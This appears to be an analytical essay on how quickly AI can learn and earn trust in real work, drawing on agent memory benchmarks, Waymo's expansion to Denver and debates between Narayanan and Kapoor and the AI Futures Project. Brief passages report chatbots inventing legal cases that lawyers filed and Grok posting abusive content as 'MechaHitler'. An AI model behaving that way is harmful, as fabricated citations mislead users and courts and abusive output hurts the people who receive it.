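In one of the six tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. The agent isn't told that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering the database's quirks helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

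The largest average gain across the six tests was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the prompt. Special memory tools didn't improve on this. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gave a gain of 20.1%, and one memory tool matched it. Two other tools, which had the system keep its own notes or playbook, gave gains of about 8%, although the margins of error are wide. Asawa and colleagues also found that systems often kept early mistaken beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

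Experience may speed up work more than it improves the final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one set of runs, the agents kept their conversation and files from problem to problem, and in the other they started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, solutions from agents with experience scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, but the early lead appeared for all five agents.

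*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks each consist of five linked assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the fixes a chip needs, then uses that list in later assignments to test the chip and write to customers. The weights stay frozen, but agents can keep notes and reusable procedures. With feedback after a failure and one chance to revise, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, the second chance typically added 5.3 percentage points.

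These scores make the agents look less capable than they are, because an agent passes an assignment only if its work meets every criterion. An agent with a 97.5% chance of meeting each of 30 independent criteria would pass only 47% of the time. The scores also don't separate ability from learning, since an agent might pass the third assignment without using anything from the first two.

In the three studies, agents using notes and long prompts could pick up useful facts about a new workplace within hours, but they did not reliably drop facts that had stopped being true. None of the studies tested updates to the weights, and none tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably score higher.

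### Patel's saxophone and Greenblatt's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the lack of continual learning is a major reason companies get so little humanlike work out of language models. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things about his taste and his audience. The models did not improve this way because they lost whatever they had picked up when a session ended.

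Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, so that no student learns to play. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. In December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release early forms of continual learning in 2026, but that matching people's ability to learn this way might take another five to ten years.

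Playing the saxophone is a good example of a skill that a memo can't convey. Editing a podcast is a more mixed case. Patel's editors learned declarative knowledge about his preferences, along with something closer to calibration, such as a sense of how often his audience watches a certain kind of clip. Patel noticed that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a paragraph in the conversation. Software could save that whole conversation and supply it again later. He objects that software usually keeps only a summary, and describes Claude Code undoing a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Self-written notes also gave poor results in Asawa and colleagues' tests, which fits his complaint.

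Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that learning on the job matters but that other weaknesses usually hold models back first. In mid-2025, models couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours. Greenblatt thought they typically failed because they handled long tasks badly or got confused, and that better memory wouldn't have fixed either problem. He thought ordinary retraining, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. In his view, people learn better on the job than models do because they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each attempt, and AI was improving at both.

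Events since then favour Greenblatt on software. By November 2026, the best models could finish about a week's worth of such work, and they had improved through better training before release, with their weights still frozen in use. The question is still open for jobs like Patel's editing, where success depends on one client's taste, which general training can't include. A model that does a week's work well but has to relearn the client's preferences every week would still be frustrating to work with.

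### Pooling experience across copies

Patel expects AI's effects to be delayed while models lack continual learning and to speed up sharply once they have it. Copies of a model could merge what they have learned, which people can't do, so a single AI might in effect learn every job at once.

AI systems could plausibly acquire knowledge and much of skill quickly. Every copy can receive new knowledge the same day. If 10,000 copies each handle 100 difficult conversations, the developer has a million to train on, more than any doctor has in a career. Training still requires some sign of whether each conversation went well, and a million repetitions of an easy case would teach little.

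Calibration gains less. The clinic in the earlier example needs 100 weeks and 5,000 patients to estimate a 2% base rate. Copies elsewhere can't make its patients arrive faster, but their data can reduce the number it needs. Suppose records from a thousand other clinics show that rates average 2% and typically differ from that by half a percentage point (one standard deviation). The clinic would need 784 patients of its own to reach the same precision, because that is when the standard error, √(0.02 × 0.98/n), falls to half a point. The pooled records provide as much information as about 784 local patients, which shortens the wait from 100 weeks to about 84.

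Adding another thousand clinics would barely help, because the half-point spread comes from real differences between clinics. If clinics were more alike, with a spread of a quarter of a point, the pooled records would be worth about 3,100 local patients and the wait would be around 37 weeks. A model that accounted for why clinics differ could also narrow the spread.

Copies can build a shared track record only if they are alike in the ways that affect their errors, and copies that keep separate notes may not be. Hospitals could still pool their copies' track records for tasks the notes don't affect, or agree to use the same notes.

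### Adding up the time

The four kinds need not come one after another. A hospital can gather its documents while the supplier trains the model on simulated patients and an analyst checks the model's risk estimates against old outcomes. The track record is different, because it should describe the system that staff will actually use. If the first three kinds proceed in parallel and the record starts once the system is fixed, then

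total time = max(K, S, C) + R

where K, S and C are the times needed for knowledge, skill and local calibration, and R is the time needed for the record.

Suppose gathering documents takes two weeks, simulated practice takes six and building a track record takes 20. Documents, practice and calibration can proceed at the same time, but the track record can start only when all three are finished. If the hospital has good records of past outcomes, calibration takes an afternoon and the total is 26 weeks. If it must wait 100 weeks for those records, the total is 120 weeks. Now suppose better pretraining cuts the practice to one week. The first hospital saves four weeks, because gathering documents becomes the slowest of the three steps. The second saves nothing, because it still has to wait 100 weeks for its records.

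The sum changes if the stages overlap. Shadow running can start the record early, and good results from similar hospitals can shorten it. But some calibration has to wait until staff act on the system's advice, because their reactions alter the outcomes. If the hospital then adjusts the system, part of the record may have to start again.

Frequent updates can also keep a record from becoming long enough. Suppose the hospital needs 20 weeks of evidence and the supplier releases a major update every 13. If none of the old record applies after an update, the hospital never has more than 13 weeks. If a share c of the accumulated record still applies after each update, the record's length just before each update approaches 13/(1 − c) weeks. With c at 30%, that limit is under 19 weeks, so the hospital never reaches 20. With c at 50%, it has 20 weeks of usable evidence after about 36 weeks.

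Cursor's five-hour versions are an extreme case because none lasts long enough to build much of a record, but people can judge the procedure that produces the updates. At nearly five updates a day, Cursor could release 300 in about two months. If none caused trouble, then by the rule of three, the chance of the next one causing trouble would be below about 1%. This estimate covers only trouble that shows up quickly. Programmers notice a broken command at once, but a model that had become slightly worse at spotting cancer could go through hundreds of updates before anyone noticed.

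### A driverless taxi service enters Denver

In Waymo's expansion to Denver, these times added up to about a year. In early September 2025, the company said it would test there for a long period with people at the wheel, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Driverless rides for employees began in July 2026, after several months of preparation that included familiarising the driving software with the city. The first members of the public rode on 1 September. The driverless stage therefore began after roughly ten months, and the employee-only period lasted less than two.

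The ten months cover several kinds of experience. Maps and local traffic rules are declarative knowledge. Driving on snow is a skill, and Denver was one of the cities Waymo picked for their cold weather. Judging how likely a Denver driver is to run a red light takes local calibration. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the company's routine for any new city. Engineers compare the software's driving with a proven baseline, look for local peculiarities and refine the software where necessary. They validate the result on real roads and in simulation, then release it in regular updates. Waymo reports that the peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", as one would expect if most of what the fleet learns transfers between cities.

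The dates don't show which of these tasks delayed Denver, or how much of the time was spent on depots and staff. Snow alone is an unlikely explanation, because San Diego and Tampa reached the driverless stage and the first public rides at about the same times as Denver. The company is entering cities in parallel. It carried the public in five cities when it chose Denver and in 14 a year later, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reports, though it covers only part of each.

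Opening to the public takes time too. Waymo planned to start driving without anyone at the wheel in Dallas in late 2025, and it began inviting members of the public there in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026). Anyone in Dallas could hail a taxi from 4 August, after nearly 150,000 invited riders had used the service. In Nashville, moving from invited riders to the general public took less than three months, from April to 25 June. Some of this difference may reflect how many cars Waymo had available, so the invitation period doesn't measure only the time needed to earn trust.

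A safety record from the city itself takes longer than any of these stages. Atlanta is the best guide, because its service is older. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and drivers no safer than average would have a 30% chance of having none. Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo is safer than average would take about 13.5 million miles without such a crash. Waymo was already carrying the public in Atlanta by September 2025, so at its average pace up to March, the remaining 8 million miles would take at least another ten months. Crashes with any injury are more common, so they can be measured sooner, and the reduction in them was already statistically significant.

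For a new city, then, the track record takes longest to acquire if it has to come from that city and cover serious crashes. In Denver, Waymo relied on its record elsewhere instead of waiting for a local one. Its whole fleet adds more than 4 million miles to that record each week, enough to match Atlanta's 13.5 million in under a month. Whether the record justifies relying on the taxis in Denver depends on how similar the two situations are. The Ojai, one of the cars meant for Denver, has newer technology designed for snowier conditions, so the earlier miles may be a poorer guide to how it performs. Waymo itself repeats some steps when it changes vehicles. For example, it put a specialist back in the car when it began testing its software in a Hyundai model in July.

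A taxi service in Denver has to wait for winter to get experience carrying riders through the city's snow, and a bigger fleet can't shorten that wait. A service that admitted its first public riders on 1 September had not yet carried any of them through a Denver snowstorm, even though the other taxis had driven millions of miles in Phoenix.

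## Arguments about speed limits that confuse the kinds

Either side of the dispute over speed limits could cite Waymo's arrival in Denver. The company took about ten months to start driverless rides there, but it had begun working on driverless cars more than fifteen years earlier. It spent the fifteen years mostly teaching its cars to drive and the ten months mostly preparing for particular cities, so neither period is a good guide to how long the other kind of work takes.

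Several well-known arguments about speed limits start with evidence about one kind of experience and end with a conclusion about all four. Each argument appears below as numbered premises, with the kind of experience each premise concerns in brackets.

### Passing a professional examination

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass. It is tempting to reason as follows:

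1. The model scores higher on the bar exam than most new lawyers. (Declarative knowledge, with some skill)
2. People who pass the exam are fit to practise law. (All four kinds, in people)
3. So the model is fit to practise law. (All four kinds, in a model)

The bar exam works for people because regulators can assume a lot about them that it doesn't test. Someone who passes has usually spent three years at law school, can remember what a client told her last week, and will probably join a firm where a senior lawyer checks her work. Regulators also have decades of evidence about how people who pass perform as lawyers. None of this automatically applies to a model, so the same score is weaker evidence that it is fit to practice.

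Narayanan and Kapoor reject this inference in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because the answers are clear. Drafting a court filing is harder to test because lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to do it, but automating it would change the profession far more.

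GPT-4's results on different parts of the bar exam support this. The researcher Eric Martínez compared the model with people who had passed, and estimated that it ranked near the middle overall but only around the 15th percentile on the essays. Writing an essay is closer to a lawyer's work than answering multiple-choice questions is.

The argument is stronger if its second premise is about models instead of people. Perhaps models that score higher on exams also tend to do better at real work, so a very high score would be evidence of skill that the exam doesn't test. Narayanan's conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

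Reliability here includes whether an agent gives consistent results and copes with small changes in its surroundings. An accuracy of 70% could mean that an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of its tasks, so a firm could give it those and have people do the rest. It could also mean that the agent has a 30% chance of failing at any task, and so less than a 3% chance of completing ten in a row. Exam scores usually don't distinguish between the two.

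Even if exam scores predicted skill perfectly, they would not show how often the judges in one county give tenants more time to pay, or how the model's past clients fared. The exam result supports the smaller claim that a model that already knows the rules and leading cases in an area of law can skip the months a lawyer new to that area may spend learning them.

### Two decades of self-driving cars

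Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument from driving has a similar gap:

1. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. (Skill)
2. Driving took so long because safety limited how much each round of learning could grow. (Skill and earned trust)
3. In other consequential fields, mistakes are also costly and simulation is also difficult. (Skill and earned trust)
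4. So AI will take decades to spread through those fields. (All four kinds)

How far this argument extends depends on what the two decades were spent on. The table gives a rough division.

| Period | What happened | Main gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | Robot cars raced in a desert and a mock town | Skill |
| 2009–2020 | Google's cars, later Waymo's, drove on public roads, usually with a person ready to take over | Skill, maps and other local facts, evidence for removing the person |
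| 2020–2022 | Waymo ran small driverless services | Track record, facts that came to light in use |
| 2023–2026 | Waymo's driverless miles grew from about 1 million to 271 million | Track record, local calibration in new cities |

Acquiring skill seems to have taken up most of the first sixteen years, but developers lacked methods as well as driving data. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs only around 2012, so developers couldn't have made full use of the extra data if robot cars had driven a hundred times as far in 2008. Developers therefore spent part of the two decades inventing methods, which isn't deployment experience.

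A company starting today would begin with those methods. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that Waymo's current system includes a vision-language model, which connects images with words, and a component that predicts what other road users will do. A general model of this kind could supply some of what Waymo's early cars had to learn from scratch.

Safety also limited the learning of skill less than the argument implies. With a trained person at the wheel, a company could collect data for as many miles as it could afford, because the person could usually prevent a crash. Safety was a tighter limit on removing that person, because the company first needed evidence that the car could drive safely without them.

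Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that driving on real roads is important. Waymo first limited its service to a part of suburban Phoenix with new roads, a grid layout and reliable sunshine. In Skorburg's account, driving there gave the company data that simulators couldn't, and these data let it train cars for harder conditions. This is plausible, since by early 2020 Waymo had simulated about 15 billion miles and driven only about 20 million on public roads, so it would have had plenty of miles if simulated ones were enough. But the real miles also provided evidence that the cars were safe, so we can't tell from this history whether Waymo needed them to improve the cars' skill or to prove their safety.

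Once the driverless service had a good record, it grew quickly. From January 2023 to June 2026, its total mileage doubled about every five months on average. Tsui puts the total at just over 170 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the 271 million miles came in the first half of 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that growth has since steadied and that the company's safety advantage hasn't shrunk as the service has expanded.

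The limit was stricter for companies with worse records. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, and that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe poor safety helped cause both failures. Cruise lost permission to keep using its cars, which depends on trust, even though the cars could drive as well as before.

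Other fields share only some of these delays. If a system books restaurant tables, its mistakes do little harm, so a developer can let it learn from live bookings and build a track record at the same time. A field with a faithful simulator may need a long track record but little live practice. Some fields could be slower than driving. A crash is obvious within seconds, but a psychiatrist may need months to find out that an antidepressant was the wrong choice.

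Narayanan and Kapoor could make their case without relying on how long self-driving cars took. They could argue instead that where mistakes can do serious harm, people should expand a system's use only as far as the evidence from its earlier use justifies. That premise concerns earned trust, so it would still hold if AI learned every skill overnight. But it implies decades of delay only where evidence arrives slowly. Narayanan said that a long delay in reaching reliability was the most likely outcome but "not logically required" (Cotra and Narayanan).

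In his 2026 keynote, he offers a related rule of thumb. For now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or operate automatically. Utah's acne prescriber fits the rule because it works automatically but isn't general-purpose. A general chatbot that advises a doctor also fits because the doctor still makes the decision.

### Teenagers who learn to drive in twenty hours

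The AI Futures Project's answer to the driving argument is mainly about skill:

1. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. (Skill)
2. AI takes longer because it learns less from the same amount of data. (Skill)
3. Nothing prevents future AI from learning as efficiently as people, or more so. (Skill)
4. So the slow development of self-driving cars doesn't show that AI has a speed limit. (All four kinds)

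At 25 miles an hour, twenty hours of driving practice covers only 500 miles. But a sixteen-year-old has spent her whole life learning to see, judge distances and predict what other people will do, and she has probably watched her parents drive for hundreds of hours. An AI system's closest equivalent is broad pretraining, so the example supports the view that earlier general learning can greatly reduce the practice a new skill requires.

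In Cotra's numerical version of this idea, a model that had made 10 million attempts at various video games might then need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will make AI learn efficiently everywhere. They note that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

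Efficient learning reduces the number of cases a model needs, but each case still takes as long to finish. Suppose a model needs to learn from lawsuits that each last two years. A developer who followed 10,000 new lawsuits at once would have all the outcomes after about two years, and would wait just as long if the model needed only 100. Records of old lawsuits could remove the wait, but only if they contained what the model needed to learn.

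The example also leaves out why licensing authorities let teenagers drive. They rely on the record of human drivers as a class, including how often young people who pass the test go on to crash. Nobody expects a teenager to show from her own record that she is no more dangerous than the average American driver, which would require 275 million miles without a death, or about 39,000 years of driving at 7,000 miles a year.

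That record is not very reassuring. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, so states give them more freedom in stages. In California, a teenager can get a learner's permit at fifteen and a half. She must then hold it for six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice before she can take the test at sixteen. For another year, she can't drive late at night or carry other teenagers without an older adult in the car, with a few exceptions. Even if she could drive passably after twenty hours of practice, she would wait eighteen months for a licence without these restrictions.

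A new AI model could inherit a track record in a similar way, from earlier models that the same developer built by similar methods and that passed the same tests. But a developer may release only a few major models, while a state licenses thousands of new drivers every year. A new model may also come from a training method that no earlier model used, whereas new drivers have much the same brains as drivers a generation ago.

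Licensing drivers and deploying driving models differ in another way, even if the class is large and its members are alike. Suppose one new driver in a hundred is dangerous. A state that licenses a million drivers can expect about 10,000 dangerous ones and plan for them. If one in a hundred new driving models is dangerous and a company installs one model in a million cars, the average number of dangerous cars is still 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that all million are dangerous.

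The teenage example is more useful if it includes the licence as well as the lessons. A developer could train a model quickly, and a regulator could approve it based on the record of similar models, with restrictions that relax as its own record grows. Waymo already does something like this by carrying employees first, then invited riders, then the public. More efficient learning would shorten the training, but it would shorten the restricted period only if the regulator also had good reason to relax the restrictions sooner.

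### Hundreds of millions of conversations a day

The AI Futures Project also points out that people have a few hundred million conversations with ChatGPT every day. It asks how efficient a model's learning would have to become before it could extract something useful from them. As an argument against a speed limit, this becomes:

1. People have hundreds of millions of conversations with AI models every day. (No particular kind)
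2. These conversations contain what models need to learn from use. (All four kinds)
3. A model that learned efficiently enough could extract it. (Declarative knowledge and skill)
4. So models are already getting the experience they need. (All four kinds)

The second premise is plausible for programming. A user runs the code, pastes in the error message and asks for a correction, so the conversation often includes the outcome. In medicine, a user describes a headache, gets advice and closes the window, so the conversation looks the same whether the headache goes away or turns out to be a brain tumour.

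Some people do return to say what happened. If there are 300 million conversations a day, 5% of them concern health, and users report an outcome in 1% of those, the developer gets 150,000 outcomes a day, more than any doctor sees in a lifetime. Who reports outcomes may therefore matter more than how many are reported.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same symptom and 50 of them have a serious illness. If 20% of the seriously ill people report back, but only 2% of the others do, the developer will hear from 10 people who are seriously ill and 19 who aren't. From those reports, the illness would seem to affect 34% of people with the symptom, when the true figure is 5%. A thousand times as many conversations would make the estimate more precise, and a model that learned more efficiently would reach it sooner, but it would still be about 34%.

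Live conversations are also hard to use for teaching skill. Reinforcement learning often compares many attempts at the same task, but live interactions can't be replayed, as Feng (2026) explains in *Learning on the job*, a talk about training agents on real work. If a model upsets a client with a blunt question, the developer can't restore her earlier mood and try a gentler question.

Conversations with the public also provide little local calibration, since a developer may not know which hospital a person went to. And they don't give the hospital a track record for the AI, because the developer owns the logs and the hospital can't inspect them.

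A developer could fix the reporting problem fairly cheaply by choosing people at random and asking them a month later what happened. If 10,000 of them agreed to share their medical records, the developer could estimate a 5% rate to within about half a percentage point. It would need many more people to study rare illnesses and would have to follow up those who didn't reply. With that follow-up, daily conversations could supply far more experience than any hospital does, at least for conditions that become clear within a month. The argument works best when developers deliberately collect outcomes instead of assuming that the conversations already include them.

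### Doctors and lawyers who already use AI

The AI Futures Project's evidence about adoption doesn't depend on how models learn:

1. Most doctors and lawyers already use AI, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. (Reliance, whether earned or not)
2. The most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious. (Reliance, whether earned or not)
3. So concern about safety won't delay AI's spread by decades. (Earned trust)

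The group cites two studies for the first premise, one in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. One member, a doctor, says he and his colleagues often ask a model to look for problems in a treatment plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that many such figures count mundane uses. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access to a technology from regular use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

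The 76% and 12% figures come from surveys that asked different questions, so they don't settle how many doctors rely on AI for serious decisions. They are also two years old, and more doctors probably rely on it that way now. Even if every doctor did, that wouldn't show that the evidence justified it.

Some people clearly rely on AI more than the evidence justifies. Lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. In July 2025, after an update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions once it returned. The AI Futures Project uses this episode to argue that safety failures don't necessarily slow adoption. The episode is good evidence for that claim and equally good evidence that people will use a system without checking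 whether it has earned their trust.

Other informal use may be reasonable. A doctor who asks a chatbot what she might have missed still decides what to do, so a bad suggestion usually wastes only a minute or two. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even an unreliable model can be useful for finding errors. But her experience would be weak grounds for letting the model prescribe on its own, because she never saw what happens when nobody rejects its bad suggestions.

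Informal use also does little to build a track record. If a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital has no log of the advice and can't compare it with what happened to the patient. Even if thousands of doctors did this for years, the hospital would have no better evidence than before. If it allowed the same use through its own software, it could start recording outcomes right away.

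Informal use does show that people can and will adopt AI in high-stakes work before it has earned their trust. A speed limit based on trust therefore depends partly on whether people choose to enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In their newsletter, they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction" and argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI systems.

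Second Thoughts reads the essay similarly, reducing it to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in control and not to cut back on safety. A hospital that let an untested system prescribe blood thinners tomorrow would be making a different choice, which wouldn't show that the prediction was wrong.

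Second Thoughts also warns anyone relying on that choice that bold companies, or countries with few rules, might adopt AI early and outcompete the cautious. Whether this matters depends on what a speed limit is meant to cover. Cotra told Narayanan that the most cautious users in medicine and law might delay the replacement of every last job for a long time, but that she was asking where the first drastic effects would occur. The AI Futures Project expects them to come from AI companies, governments and armed forces. A limit on AI's spread through hospitals would be weak evidence about what happens inside an AI company, where regulation is light and staff can test much of the work on computers.

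Trust can also fall behind the evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". They now describe bottlenecks as the starting point of analysis, and ask, for example, whether regulators could speed up drug trials without losing the benefits of testing. On this view, some speed limits are worth raising, but not all.

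### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out views that Narayanan and Kapoor share with three people who wrote *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Until then, they expected industries to hand over tasks slowly, as each became convinced that AI was reliable enough and built the necessary infrastructure. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years. But none would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029, and all thought it might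 still be unfit for work that requires very high assurance.

In effect, they agreed that good test results don't by themselves justify reliance. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should regularly examine the most advanced models. The *AI 2027* team added that handing over important decisions might make sense later, once developers had rigorously shown that the systems were safe. That condition requires earned trust, though not necessarily a long track record.

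The main disagreement was over skill and the ability to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers couldn't build strong AGI in a laboratory because it would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicted that AI progress would speed up sharply once AI could do AI research itself. It also expected developers to fix the kind of unreliability AI shows when booking flights within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

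The *AI 2027* side has since moved further from the other side. Its three contributors to the joint article gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. A year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Kapoor and colleagues give more weight to open-ended research, where expert reviewers rejected papers that leading AI agents produced.

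Both pieces of evidence concern skill. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will soon have the skill for most professional work, and Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong that AI needs to learn it through use. A hospital would still have to decide what evidence it needed before letting such a system prescribe without a doctor, and the joint article doesn't say how much would be enough.

### A speed limit for one field

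The claim that "AI will take decades to transform law" is hard to test because it doesn't specify which legal work is meant, who will check the AI's work or what evidence would be enough. Suppose a city is considering an AI system that would defend tenants against eviction without a lawyer reviewing its work. The system knows housing law from its training and has practised interviews with simulated tenants. The city's old court files show how often local judges give tenants more time. The system still lacks a track record of real cases.

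The city has to decide how rare serious mistakes must be, such as missing a deadline that costs a tenant her home. Let p be the highest rate it will accept, r the number of cases the system handles each week, and d the number of weeks before the outcome of a case is clear. By the rule of three, if the system makes no serious mistakes, the track record will take

time = 3/(p × r) + d

If the city accepts at most one serious mistake in 1,000 cases, it needs 3,000 cases without one. At 50 cases a week, that takes 60 weeks. If each outcome takes another 13 weeks to become clear, the total is 73 weeks. A single serious mistake would raise the number of cases needed to about 4,700 and the total to about 107 weeks.

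| Change | Time for a faultless record |
|---|---|
| No change | 73 weeks |
| Ten similar cities pool their cases | 19 weeks |
| The city accepts one mistake in 100 cases | 19 weeks |
| The system learns housing law twice as fast | 73 weeks |
| The courts decide cases in half the time | About 67 weeks |

Pooling cases and accepting more mistakes save the same amount of time here, but only accepting more mistakes puts tenants at higher risk. Even if an unlimited number of cities pooled their cases, the city would have to wait 13 weeks for the first outcomes. The courts impose that part of the limit, and the rest depends on how many cases the cities will share and how much risk they will accept.

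The right level of risk also depends on what tenants would do otherwise. Most American tenants facing eviction have no lawyer, so a system that makes a serious mistake in one case in 100 might still be much better than nothing. If the city compared the system with a good housing lawyer, it might reasonably demand a far lower error rate.

The claim would then be that an AI system can't earn the right to defend this city's tenants unsupervised in less than 73 weeks, if the city requires fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 cases and counts only its own cases. Earlier evidence that justified a shorter trial, such as good results on thousands of the city's old cases, could refute this claim. Better skill alone wouldn't. Narayanan told Cotra that he would be impressed by a system that had learned, mostly in a laboratory, to talk to a client and draft an effective legal complaint. Such a system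 would be strong evidence that lawyers' skills don't require live practice, but the city would still need to see how its tenants fared.
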